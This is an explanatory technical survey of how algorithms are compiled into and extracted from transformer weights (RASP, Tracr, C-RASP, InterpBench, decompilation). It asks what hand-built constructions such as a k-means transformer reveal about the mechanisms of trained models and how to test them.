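The training data also affect what the weights do in cases the loss doesn't cover, such as inputs in unseen directions or long strings with a narrow majority. A construction is therefore a good prediction of what training will produce if it reaches the lowest loss possible for the architecture on the training data, and if no other weights do equally well by a different method. Researchers could check this by hand for one linear layer, but nobody has checked it for a language model trained on text.

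## Programs compiled into transformer weights

Researchers worked out the weights for clustering, regression and majority voting one algorithm at a time. A compiler automates this work. A person writes a short program, and the compiler turns each operation into attention or feed-forward weights.

### RASP, a programming language for transformers

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, introduced RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language. A RASP program works on sequences that have one value per token. Two of them are built in: `tokens` is the input itself, and `indices` is the list of positions 0, 1, 2 and so on. The main operations correspond to parts of a transformer:

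| RASP operation | What it computes | Part of the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Elementwise, such as `tokens == "x"` | A new value at each position from the values already there | Feed-forward block |
| `select(keys, queries, condition)` | A yes-or-no table of which positions each position reads from | Attention pattern |
| `aggregate(selector, values)` | The average of the values at the selected positions | Attention output |

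Three lines are enough to compute, at every position, what fraction of the tokens so far are x:

```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For the input xacx, `is_x` is 1, 0, 0, 1. Each position averages these values over itself and all earlier positions, which gives 1, ½, ⅓ and ½.

How a program's lines depend on one another determines how many layers and attention heads it needs. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of the predicted sizes on eight tasks, and the best runs exceeded 99.5% accuracy on seven of them. For reversing a string, removing one of the two layers cut the average accuracy from 99.9% to 23.1%. For sorting, one layer did as well as the predicted two, apparently because the model had learned to count how often each symbol of a small alphabet occurs. A program therefore shows what size is sufficient,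 but a trained model may solve the task differently. The learned attention clearly resembled the program's in only two tasks, and only partly in one of those.

### How Tracr produces the weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presented a compiler that produces actual weights, which Weiss and colleagues had not done. Tracr first works out every value that each variable in the program can take. It then translates each operation into a block of weights, assigns the blocks to layers, and gives each variable its own slots in the token vector.

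For the fraction program, the token vector has 14 entries. Twelve of them hold the input, including one-hot codes for the letter and its position and a constant 1. The other two are for `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, and they fill up as the input passes through the model:

| Stage | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, attention | no change | no change | no change | no change |
| Layer 1, feed-forward block: `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
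| Layer 2, attention: `frac_prevs` | 1 | ½ | ⅓ | ½ |
| Layer 2, feed-forward block | no change | no change | no change | no change |

Half of the model does nothing, because every layer must have an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, even when the program doesn't need both.

The feed-forward block that computes `is_x` is a lookup table with an output for each letter. For numerical inputs, Tracr divides the range into small intervals and assigns an output to each. The attention weights are also a table. Because the position codes are one-hot, the product QᵀK can have a 1 for every permitted pair of positions and a 0 for the rest. Tracr multiplies these scores by 100, so a position outside the selection gets e^(−100) ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ times the weight of a selected one.

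A selector can also be empty, but softmax weights always sum to 1. Tracr therefore puts an extra token at the start of every input and gives it a score of ½, so it receives the weight only if no other token scores 1. The k-means transformer has no such default for empty clusters. The extra token also helps with counting. If a head divides its attention equally between this token and w others, the token's share is 1/(1 + w), and a feed-forward block can recover w from that share.

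### Unrealistic assumptions and C-RASP

Yang and Chiang list three strong assumptions in RASP. It relies on averaging hard attention, its selectors can use conditions that are not dot products, and its feed-forward blocks can compute any function. Tracr produces real weights, but to do so it restricts the selectors, sets a maximum input length, and only approximates numerical functions. It also leaves out layer normalization and reserves a variable's slots in every layer, even if only one layer uses them. Lindner and colleagues expect real models to reuse the same dimensions for several features. Current language models are even further from these assumptions because, as *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) points out, they normalize their tokens, often have no biases in their feed-forward blocks, and encode positions differently.

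C-RASP, which Yang and Chiang introduced in 2024, drops several of these assumptions by restricting what programs can do. A program can count the earlier positions that meet a condition. It can also add, subtract and compare counts, and combine the results with "and" and "not". This is enough to check whether parentheses balance. At each position, the program counts the opening and closing parentheses so far and records a violation if there are more closing ones. The string balances if there are no violations and the two totals are equal. The string `())(` has equal totals but doesn't balance, because there is a violation at the third position.

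Counting requires only uniform attention, as in the majority-vote construction, which ordinary softmax can produce exactly. Attention returns each count divided by the number of tokens so far. Two counts at the same position have the same divisor, so they can still be compared. The construction stores every value twice, with opposite signs, so each token's entries have a mean of zero. Layer normalization therefore only rescales them and does not change which count is larger. The compiled model is exact for inputs of any length.

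C-RASP still gives each variable separate slots, and it is less expressive than RASP. Yang and Chiang suspect that it cannot check the nesting of two kinds of parentheses or detect two consecutive a's. They also prove that C-RASP can simulate any softmax transformer that reads only earlier tokens, has no position codes, and computes with fixed-precision numbers.

### How much of Lloyd's algorithm a program can express

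Like a model compiled by Tracr, the k-means transformer keeps positions and cluster numbers in separate slots and uses attention to compute averages. But Tracr never overwrites a variable, so a compiled model would need ten sets of slots for the labels and centers to run ten rounds of Lloyd's algorithm. The k-means transformer erases old values and reuses one set.

The update step is easy to write in RASP. Suppose the input lists the points and then the centers. Let `label` be each point's cluster, with a dummy value for the centers, and let `number` be each center's own number:

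```
same   = select(label, number, ==)
center = aggregate(same, position)
```

The second line gives each center the mean of its points, with one such line for every coordinate.

The assignment step is harder because a RASP selector evaluates each pair of positions separately, and whether a center is nearest to a point depends on where the other centers are. Weiss and colleagues found the same limit with two kinds of parentheses, where the best solution needs an extra "select-best" operation. In the k-means transformer, the softmax performs this operation.

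RASP can express Lloyd's algorithm exactly for a fixed number of clusters, dimensions and rounds. With k separate `aggregate` operations, every point can collect the positions of all k centers. An elementwise operation, which can be any function in RASP, can then compare the distances and return the number of the nearest center. Each round takes two layers, because a feed-forward block produces the labels and computing the means then requires another attention operation. This version can also handle the cases in which the k-means transformer departs from Lloyd's algorithm. The elementwise function can break ties in favor of the lower-numbered cluster, and the program can count the points in each cluster to find which centers should stay where they are.

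Tracr could compile such a program only for points from a finite list of positions, because every possible value must be listed in advance. Even then, its tables quickly become too large, since they must cover every mean that could reach the next round. Twenty distinct points have more than a million nonempty subsets, and each can have a different mean. Tracr also accepts only categories as queries and keys, so even a select-best operation would not let it score real-valued positions by distance. C-RASP is even less able to express the algorithm because its programs return only counts and truth values, not means.

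### Compiled models as answer keys

Compiled models are mainly used to test tools for finding circuits, the components of a model that carry out a particular task. These tools are hard to test on trained models because nobody knows the correct answer. In a compiled model, the correct circuit is known from the program.

Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) assembled 121 RASP programs and their compiled transformers in *TracrBench*, the largest transformer having 2.7 million parameters. They had hoped language models would write the programs, but the best one at the time, GPT-4-turbo, got only 57 of 101 right, although it solved 96% of the same tasks in Python. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes how frontier models can now write the weights of small game-playing networks directly from a description of the game, without a compiler. One of these networks uses only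 815 of its 20,486 weights. The same language models still score higher when they write ordinary code.

The main objection to compiled models is that they look nothing like trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and each variable is stored in its own place, which a tool could exploit. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a network on about 533,000 compiled models to recover each model's program from its weights. The network reproduced the program exactly in 26% of tests and produced one with the same behavior in 73%. They warn that training produces much denser and less structured weights.

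Thurnherr and Scheurer reply that a tool that works on trained models should also work on compiled ones, so compiled models are useful for testing tools even if they are unsuitable for tool development. Lindner and colleagues likewise call such tests "a minimum bar", but add that some tools might rely on features that only trained models have, in which case failing the test would not prove a tool useless.

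### Making compiled models more realistic

Lindner and colleagues compressed the token vectors by training a projection into fewer dimensions. The fraction program worked just as well with 6 entries per vector as with 14. A compressed sorting model also reached nearly perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs no longer matched the original's. The compiled model stored each number's target position as a one-hot vector, while the compressed one seemed to store it as a single number, so the program no longer correctly described how the model worked.

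Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, instead trained new transformers to match the compiled ones component by component. They ran both models on the same input, replaced the output of one component in each with its output on a different input, and trained the new model to respond to the swap as the compiled model did. They also swapped the outputs of components that have no counterpart in the program and penalized any effect on the answer. The resulting weights are distributed much like those from ordinary training. The collection has 86 models, 85 of them based on Tracr programs.

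Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the models to compare methods for finding circuits:

| Method | How it looks for the circuit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Intervenes on connections and measures the effect | Among the best |
| Subnetwork probing | Learns which components to keep | Clearly worse than ACDC |
| Edge attribution patching | Estimates effects from gradients | Poor |
| The same with integrated gradients | Combines gradients from several points | No significant difference from ACDC |

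Earlier tests had found ACDC and subnetwork probing about equally good. Gupta and colleagues trained until the models matched the program perfectly, which left very small gradients. This may partly explain the new ranking, since small gradients could put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. The circuits treated as correct may also be imperfect. When Gupta and colleagues set components to zero instead of swapping their outputs, some components supposedly outside the circuit affected the answer, though they note that researchers widely consider zeroing unreliable.

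Several newer benchmarks use the same approach. *MIB* (2025) includes a six-layer model with a known circuit for choosing the name that completes a sentence. Because the circuit is known, researchers can measure how many of the correct connections a tool finds and how many of its findings are wrong. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) provides 84 circuits with 163 labeled components to test whether AI agents can explain what each component does.

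Trained models do not always match the program, however. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) started with 30 candidate programs from TracrBench but could use only eight. In 21 cases the trained model failed to reproduce the program's behavior on new inputs, and one other program took too long to compile. Benchmarks built this way therefore overrepresent programs that are easy to train into a network.

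### Putting a program into a language model

The models in InterpBench are small and perform only one task each. In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) trained compiled algorithms into GPT-2-large, a language model already trained on ordinary text. They trained the model to solve the task, keep its predictions on other text unchanged, and make part of each token vector match the compiled model's variables layer by layer.

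The model reached 99.9% accuracy at checking parentheses, 95.0% at addition and 99.2% at counting. Noise in the part of the token vectors that held the program's variables did much more damage than noise in random directions, so the model was using those variables. On unfamiliar inputs, the results depended on the task:

| Test | With the program's variables | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
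| Parentheses, almost balanced | 96.6% | 75.3% |
| Parentheses, three times as long | 98.5% | 88.6% |
| Addition, four-digit numbers | 0.9% | 6.6% |
| Counting, three times as long | 2.8% | 3.5% |

Some of the tests go beyond what the compiled programs can do, so not every failure counts against the method. But Vergara-Browne and Soto conclude that the model does not seem to represent the same variables on inputs very different from its training data. The program is therefore a reliable ground truth only for inputs similar to that data. *A CPU Inside an LLM* writes exact circuits directly into the weights of a pretrained model, without training.

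### Extracting programs from trained transformers

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) worked in the opposite direction in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extracting programs from small transformers trained in the ordinary way. They first translated the whole model into a version of RASP that uses softmax attention. The translation is exact if a fixed linear operation can replace each layer normalization, but it is very large because every path through the model becomes a separate variable. They then removed everything that had little effect on the output and, where possible, replaced learned matrices with simple rules such as "the key equals the query".

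For a four-layer model that finds the most frequent letter in a string, this reduced the program from 16,201,616 lines to three. The short program computes each letter's share of the string and outputs the letter with the largest share, much like the majority-vote construction but with more symbols.

Huang and colleagues count an extraction as successful if the program makes the same predictions as the model on at least 90% of inputs. Their results support a conjecture from *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), which links short RASP programs to success on inputs longer than those in training:

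| Models | Worked on longer inputs? | Programs extracted |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | Yes | 8 of 8 |
| Algorithmic tasks | No | 0 of 3 |
| Formal languages | Yes | 9 of 14 |
| Formal languages | No | 0 of 3 |

A failed extraction does not prove that a model has no simple algorithm. Huang and colleagues argue that models that fail on longer inputs probably have no short program to find, but the method also failed on five formal-language models that did work on longer inputs.

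Some of the extracted programs differ from what a person would write. Tracr's sorting program finds each number's place by counting how many numbers are no larger than it. The trained model finds the smallest number above the one it has just written, using attention scores that are highest for slightly larger numbers. This search resembles the k-means transformer's search for the nearest center, and RASP's yes-or-no selectors cannot do it in one step. The output format explains part of the difference, since the trained model writes its answer one number at a time.

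For parentheses nested up to four deep, the extracted program uses uniform attention to compare the numbers of opening and closing parentheses. Models trained for two other depths gave the two symbols unequal attention weights. Training also departed from uniform attention in majority voting.

Huang and colleagues doubt that a simple program could describe a whole language model, but they think programs for parts of one might be extractable. Their evidence is the program they found for copying strings that have no repeated symbols. One attention operation records the symbol before each position, and another finds where the current symbol occurred earlier and copies the symbol that followed it. Researchers had already found this mechanism, called an induction head, in real language models.

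The method describes a model in terms of discrete tokens and positions, so it does not directly apply to a trained clustering layer, whose inputs are real-valued vectors. *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts Python programs that can handle continuous variables, but only from a special architecture that training gradually makes discrete.

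## What an exact construction shows about mechanism in trained models

A program extracted from a trained model describes weights that training has already produced. A construction is useful in the other direction, as a guess about what training will produce. To get from "these weights run Lloyd's algorithm" to "transformers trained to cluster run Lloyd's algorithm", and to check the conclusion, one has to accept four premises:

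1. The algorithm fits into a transformer of realistic size.
2. The fit comes from the architecture and not from help that the designers supplied.
3. Training tends to find weights that run the algorithm.
4. Researchers can recognize such weights when they see them.

### The algorithm fits

The general theorems about what transformers can compute cover all algorithms, so they give no reason to favor one over another. The k-means transformer has specific requirements, namely one layer per round and d + k entries per token. Clarkson and colleagues point out that the model is smaller than the problem it solves. With 512 points in 32 dimensions and ten clusters, the input contains 16,704 numbers and the final centers 320, while the construction has 252 nonzero weights. The model is smaller only if zeros are not counted, since the full matrices have 21,168 entries.

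The trained layer updates its centers differently from Lloyd's algorithm. The construction shows that the layer has enough capacity to run that algorithm exactly, so limited capacity doesn't explain the difference.

However, the fit does not single out Lloyd's algorithm, because the same template also runs soft, spherical and trimmed k-means. The weights are also less general than Lloyd's algorithm, which accepts any number of clusters. Clarkson and colleagues list as a limitation that a model trained for one number of clusters cannot handle a larger one. Similarly, hand-set weights with ten label entries can work with six centers, leaving four entries unused, but not with eleven.

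### How much the designers supplied

Clarkson and colleagues chose the token format, the attention scores and the order of operations to suit the algorithm. One way to judge how natural the fit is would be to take these choices away one at a time:

| What the designers supplied | Does the construction work without it? |
|---|---|
| Distance-based scores | Yes, with stored squared norms and a feed-forward block that squares numbers |
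| The same weights in every layer | Yes, since different layers can hold copies |
| One-hot cluster numbers | Yes, binary numbers also work |
| The limiting softmax | Only approximately |
| Room for a label in every point token | Unknown, but models trained without it did worse than Lloyd's algorithm |
| Separate, numbered tokens for the centers | No, because the centers use their numbers to find their points |

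The label entries and the numbered centers help the construction most. They set in advance that the model will sort points by cluster number, and a language model would have to learn such a format before it could use it.

When von Oswald and colleagues trained a regression model with inputs and labels in separate tokens, its first layer apparently learned to bring them together. That took only one copying step, but the k-means transformer needs a numbering of the centers that stays the same from layer to layer.

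The argument that k-means fits the transformer architecture naturally is therefore stronger for single steps than for the whole algorithm. A softmax over negative squared distances gives the nearest center the most weight in any network, and equal attention scores always produce an average. The operations that erase old values are less natural, because they exist only to undo the residual connection.

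### A natural construction that training rarely finds

Researchers had good reason to expect one particular mechanism for matching brackets. With several types of bracket, `[()]` is balanced and `([)]` is not. A program would normally check this by keeping a stack, a list of the opening brackets that are still unmatched, and comparing each closing bracket with the latest entry. Some trained transformers have attention heads that focus on the latest unmatched opening bracket, and a later construction showed that such a head is enough to solve the task when nesting depth is limited.

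Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, showed that this pattern is one of many that work. They studied two-layer transformers whose first layer outputs only the type and depth of each bracket. Under mild conditions, such a model can predict perfectly at every length only if the contributions of each matched pair cancel in the second layer. This is because inserting `()` into a string does not change which bracket may close next. If each pair left a remainder, the remainders from enough pairs would outweigh all other contributions.

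Even uniform attention can meet this condition. Suppose an opening bracket has a value v that depends on its type and depth, and the closing bracket that matches it has the value −v. For the string `[()(`, the values add up to

v([, 1) + v((, 2) − v((, 2) + v((, 2) = v([, 1) + v((, 2)

The numbers are bracket depths. Only the unmatched brackets remain, and a feed-forward block can determine that the deepest one is round. The model produces the result a stack would give, but no stack is visible in its attention pattern.

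Wen and colleagues then trained two-layer models on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and up to four levels of nesting. All the models reached at least 97% accuracy, but most of their attention patterns did not look like a stack. To measure how much the patterns varied, Wen and colleagues trained each architecture from 40 random starts and added up the squared differences between the attention weights of each pair of models:

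| Models compared | Average difference on one test string |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, with position codes | 2.20 |
| Ordinary training, without position codes | 2.27 |
| First layer fixed to output type and depth | 0.24 |
| Purely random attention patterns | 2.85 |

The patterns in two ordinary models that solve the task are almost as different as two random patterns. Fixing the first layer made the models much more alike, which suggests that restricting the architecture enough can make training predictable. Even then, the patterns changed with the learning rate and with how the first layer encoded type and depth.

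The cancellation condition was more useful than any one construction. Models that violated it less did better on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, and penalizing violations during training improved accuracy at these lengths.

Lloyd's algorithm has similar properties, which hold for any weights that run it. For example, adding two points to a cluster at equal distances on either side of its mean leaves the new center unchanged. In the running example, with points at 0, 1, 4 and 10 and centers at 0 and 1, the second center moves to 5. It still moves to 5 if we add points at 4 and 6.

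### When training provably finds a mechanism

Theorists have analyzed how induction heads form during training. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) proves that when a simplified two-layer transformer learns a minimal version of the induction-head task, its weights stay in a 19-dimensional subspace, whatever the size of the model or task. The induction head needs only three of these dimensions to form, and the paper also bounds how long this takes. On a wider class of tasks with more than one solution, the random starting weights can determine which circuit forms.

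A result of this kind would prove that Lloyd's algorithm can be learned, which is currently a guess. Clarkson and colleagues do not offer such a result, and their training setup makes one doubtful because the loss favors rules that do better than Lloyd's algorithm.

### Different weights for the same algorithm

Even if training found Lloyd's algorithm, the learned matrices could look nothing like the hand-set ones, because rotating all the queries and keys together does not change the distances between them. For any rotation U, UQ and UK give the same scores as Q and K.

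In the running example, the points find their nearest center with Q = K = P. One possible rotation gives

```
   P                      UP

   1   0   0              0.6   0   0
   0   0   0              0.8   0   0
   0   0   0              0     0   0
```

The point 4 now has the query (2.4, 3.2, 0), and the center at 1 has the key (0.6, 0.8, 0). Their squared distance is 1.8² + 2.4² = 9, the same as before. The model does exactly what the original did, though someone reading the new matrix entry by entry might think that it uses a second coordinate. There are infinitely many rotations, so, as Clarkson and colleagues note, infinitely many weight settings run the same algorithm.

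Dot-product attention allows even more freedom, because doubling Q and halving K changes no score. More generally, the scores stay the same if we multiply Q by any invertible matrix M and K by the inverse of M's transpose.

If a model also learns its own token format, as a language model does, it may represent positions and labels along rotated directions, so no single entry has to correspond to a variable of the algorithm. Wen and colleagues used a different argument to prove that a single weight matrix is not enough to identify what a transformer does. Two large transformers can share a matrix and still compute different functions, because their other layers can account for the difference.

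### Different algorithms for the same network

Different algorithms can also produce the same outputs. In the running example, Lloyd's algorithm and soft k-means with γ = 10 both move the centers from 0 and 1 to 0.5 and 7, although soft k-means does not assign each point to a single cluster. Looking inside the network can help tell such algorithms apart, but sometimes more than one interpretation still fits.

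Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* on networks small enough to search exhaustively. The networks had two small hidden layers and no attention. One network computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many formulas compute XOR, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

One approach was to look for parts of the network that compute XOR on their own, then for logic gates that match the activations of the neurons. This turned up 85 such parts, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. The other approach was to start from two formulas and search for neurons that behave like their intermediate steps. Both formulas fit perfectly, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network.

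In further experiments, larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

These counts overstate the disagreement somewhat, because they include the same formula in a different place as a separate explanation. XOR also has only four inputs, apart from a little noise, so an explanation has to be right in very few cases. A clustering model has to respond correctly to every small movement of every point, which should rule out far more explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are toy models but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

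### How a flexible comparison can fit anything

Researchers often test an explanation with swaps like those used to build InterpBench. If the network runs the proposed algorithm, the same swap should change the network's output and the algorithm's output in the same way. To carry out the swap, researchers need a map showing where the network stores each of the algorithm's variables.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the map from a network's activations to an algorithm's variables may be any reversible function, almost any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for the same task. The map itself can then perform the computation attributed to the network. The proof assumes that the network solves the task, that no layer loses information about the input, and that every layer can still produce every output. It also assumes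 a countable set of inputs and enough neurons to follow the order of the algorithm's steps.

They showed that this can happen in practice. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm checks the order in which the two names appear. When the map was a flexible neural network, the algorithm perfectly matched Pythia language models with random, untrained weights. With a map that could only rotate or reflect the activations, the match was close to perfect only for a fully trained model.

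The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that it can be learned from limited data or that it works on new inputs. In one experiment on a different task, even the flexible map did not get an algorithm above about 50%, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the map's limited capacity. But the results make an untrained model an essential control, because finding Lloyd's algorithm in a trained model does not show that training put it there if the same method also finds it in random weights.

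A construction helps because its token format fixes the map before anyone looks at the trained model. Researchers might allow a rotation within the label entries, since the trained model may encode labels differently from the hand-set code, but they do not need a map flexible enough to fit anything.

### When two models count as the same

Because a model's mechanism can be described in so many ways, it may be easier to show that two models work the same way than to describe how they work. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) defines two interpretations as equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other.

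Since nobody can list all such models, they produce variants of each network by changing components that do not matter for the task. They then check whether a network's internal activations are closer to its own variant's or to the other network's, allowing for linear transformations. If the two networks share an interpretation, both outcomes are equally likely and the score is close to 1. If a network is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0.

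The score was tested on models that decide whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Six hand-coded transformers each used a different method, four based on sorting and two on counting, and each had 100 trained variants. Pairs of models that used the same method scored high. Pairs that used different sorting methods scored 0.43 on average, while pairs of one sorting model and one counting model scored 0.01. All the models were at least 96% accurate, so their answers alone would hardly have distinguished them.

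The score also separated two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on the task of completing sentences with the right name. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits. The score averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. Some individual pairs from different families scored higher, for reasons that remain unclear.

Such a comparison could pair the k-means transformer with a trained clustering model. Rotated weights would not be a problem, because the score ignores linear transformations. But the method requires knowing which components of the trained model do not matter, and a one-layer model with only four attention operations may have no such components.

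### Why clusters among activations prove little

Attention can pull tokens together even when the model's task requires no clustering, so finding clusters among a transformer's activations is not direct evidence that it runs a clustering algorithm.

Take two tokens at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let Q, K and V all be the identity matrix, with γ = 1. Each token scores 1 with itself and 0 with the other, so its weights are 0.73 and 0.27. The first token receives (0.73, 0.27), and the residual connection turns this into (1.73, 0.27). After rescaling to length 1, the tokens are (0.99, 0.15) and (0.15, 0.99). They have moved toward each other, and more layers bring them closer still:

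| Layers | Dot product of the two tokens | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90° |
| 1 | 0.30 | 72° |
| 2 | 0.62 | 52° |
| 3 | 0.84 | 32° |

*A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers*, by Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, analyzes this effect for any number of tokens, treating the layers as continuous time and leaving out the feed-forward blocks. If the tokens start at random positions on a sphere with at least as many dimensions as there are tokens, they almost surely converge to a single point. This happens because random tokens in that many dimensions almost surely start in the same half of the sphere, and attention keeps pulling the outermost ones inward.

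Convergence to one point would be useless for clustering, but in simulations the tokens first gather in several long-lasting groups. Geshkovski and colleagues could not explain this stage theoretically. They also saw groups form in ALBERT, a trained language model that uses the same weights in every layer, as it processed a paragraph from Wikipedia.

A 2026 online forum post compared trained language models with copies that had random weights. In GPT-2 Large, random weights pushed most pairs of tokens close together within about five layers. The trained weights kept them much farther apart, although around half of the tokens still belonged to some cluster. The trained models typically had about 50 clusters, and the random ones had fewer. In a trained ALBERT model, the tokens collapsed to a single point when the model ran for many more layers than in training. The post's interpretation is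 that the architecture pushes tokens together and training produces weights that counteract this.

The number 50 depends partly on the method, which counted even two nearby tokens as a cluster. Random weights also produce clusters, so the presence of clusters cannot show that a model has learned a clustering algorithm.

The points in the k-means transformer never move, so its tokens do not come together in this way either. Points in the same cluster come to share a label but not a position. Anyone looking for Lloyd's algorithm in a trained model would have to look for those labels.

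### Tests for Lloyd's algorithm in a trained model

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets a demanding standard for claims about mechanism. It calls for a feature or circuit that predicts the ability, an intervention that removes the ability, another that restores it, and a simple mathematical model that predicts when the ability appears. A construction can make these tests more precise because it gives a numerical prediction for each intervention.

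For the k-means transformer, the obvious place to intervene is halfway through a layer, when the points have their new labels but the centers have not yet moved. In the first layer of the running example, the point 0 is in the first cluster and the points 1, 4 and 10 are in the second. The construction predicts these results:

| Change to the labels | New centers |
|---|---|
| None | 0 and 5 |
| Move the point 1 to the first cluster | 0.5 and 7 |
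| Set all labels to zero | 3.75 and 3.75 |
| Set all labels to zero, then restore them | 0 and 5 |

If a trained layer gave these results, they would show that its label entries control how it moves the centers. Comparing weights and attention maps, as Clarkson and colleagues did, cannot show this, because a component can have the expected weights and attention pattern without affecting the output.

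Moving the points slightly would test whether the layer computes a mean. If the points 1, 4 and 10 all move 0.1 to the right and the centers start where they did before, Lloyd's algorithm puts the second center at 5.1 instead of 5. A layer that moved its centers twice as far would put it at 9.2 instead of 9. The center shifts by 0.1 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, so this test could show whether the trained layer beats Lloyd's algorithm by overshooting.

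Intermediate states matter as well, because different algorithms can reach nearly the same result through different steps. Soft k-means with γ = ½ has centers at 0.51 and 7.00 after two rounds, almost the same as Lloyd's algorithm, but its centers were at 0.48 and 4.88 after the first. In a stack of layers, one would compare the centers after every layer. The single trained layer is repeated by ordinary code, so the comparison would test only the update rule.

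Unusual inputs can be more revealing than typical ones. The table gives the centers after one round. The ordinary program assigns ties to the first cluster and leaves the center of an empty cluster in place, and soft k-means uses γ = ½:

| Input | k-means transformer | Ordinary program | Soft k-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points 0, 1, 4, 10; centers 0 and 1 | 0 and 5 | 0 and 5 | 0.48 and 4.88 |
| A tie: points 0, 2, 4; centers 0 and 4 | 0 and 4 | 1 and 4 | 0.67 and 3.33 |
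| An empty cluster: points 0, 1, 4, 10; centers 0 and 30 | 3.75 and 3.75 | 3.75 and 30 | 3.75 and 10 |

A model that shared the construction's odd behavior would match it much better than one that only clustered well. For example, at any γ the construction moves the center of an empty cluster to the mean of all the points, which serves no purpose in Lloyd's algorithm. The result for ties does depend on γ, so a trained layer with a softer softmax could handle ties differently and still use the same basic mechanism.

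A good answer from a language model that receives the numbers in a prompt would be even weaker evidence. If asked to split 0, 1, 4 and 10 into two groups, the model could cut the list at the largest gap, which gives the best grouping, {0, 1, 4} and {10}, without computing any centers. It could also write out the rounds of Lloyd's algorithm as text, which would show that it can write out the steps but not that its layers carry them out in a single pass. A better test would be to give the model the starting centers 0 and 1 and ask for the centers after two rounds, with no written steps. The correct answer is 0.5 and 7. Researchers could then look for the intermediate centers, 0 and 5, in the activations and change them to see whether the answer changes accordingly.
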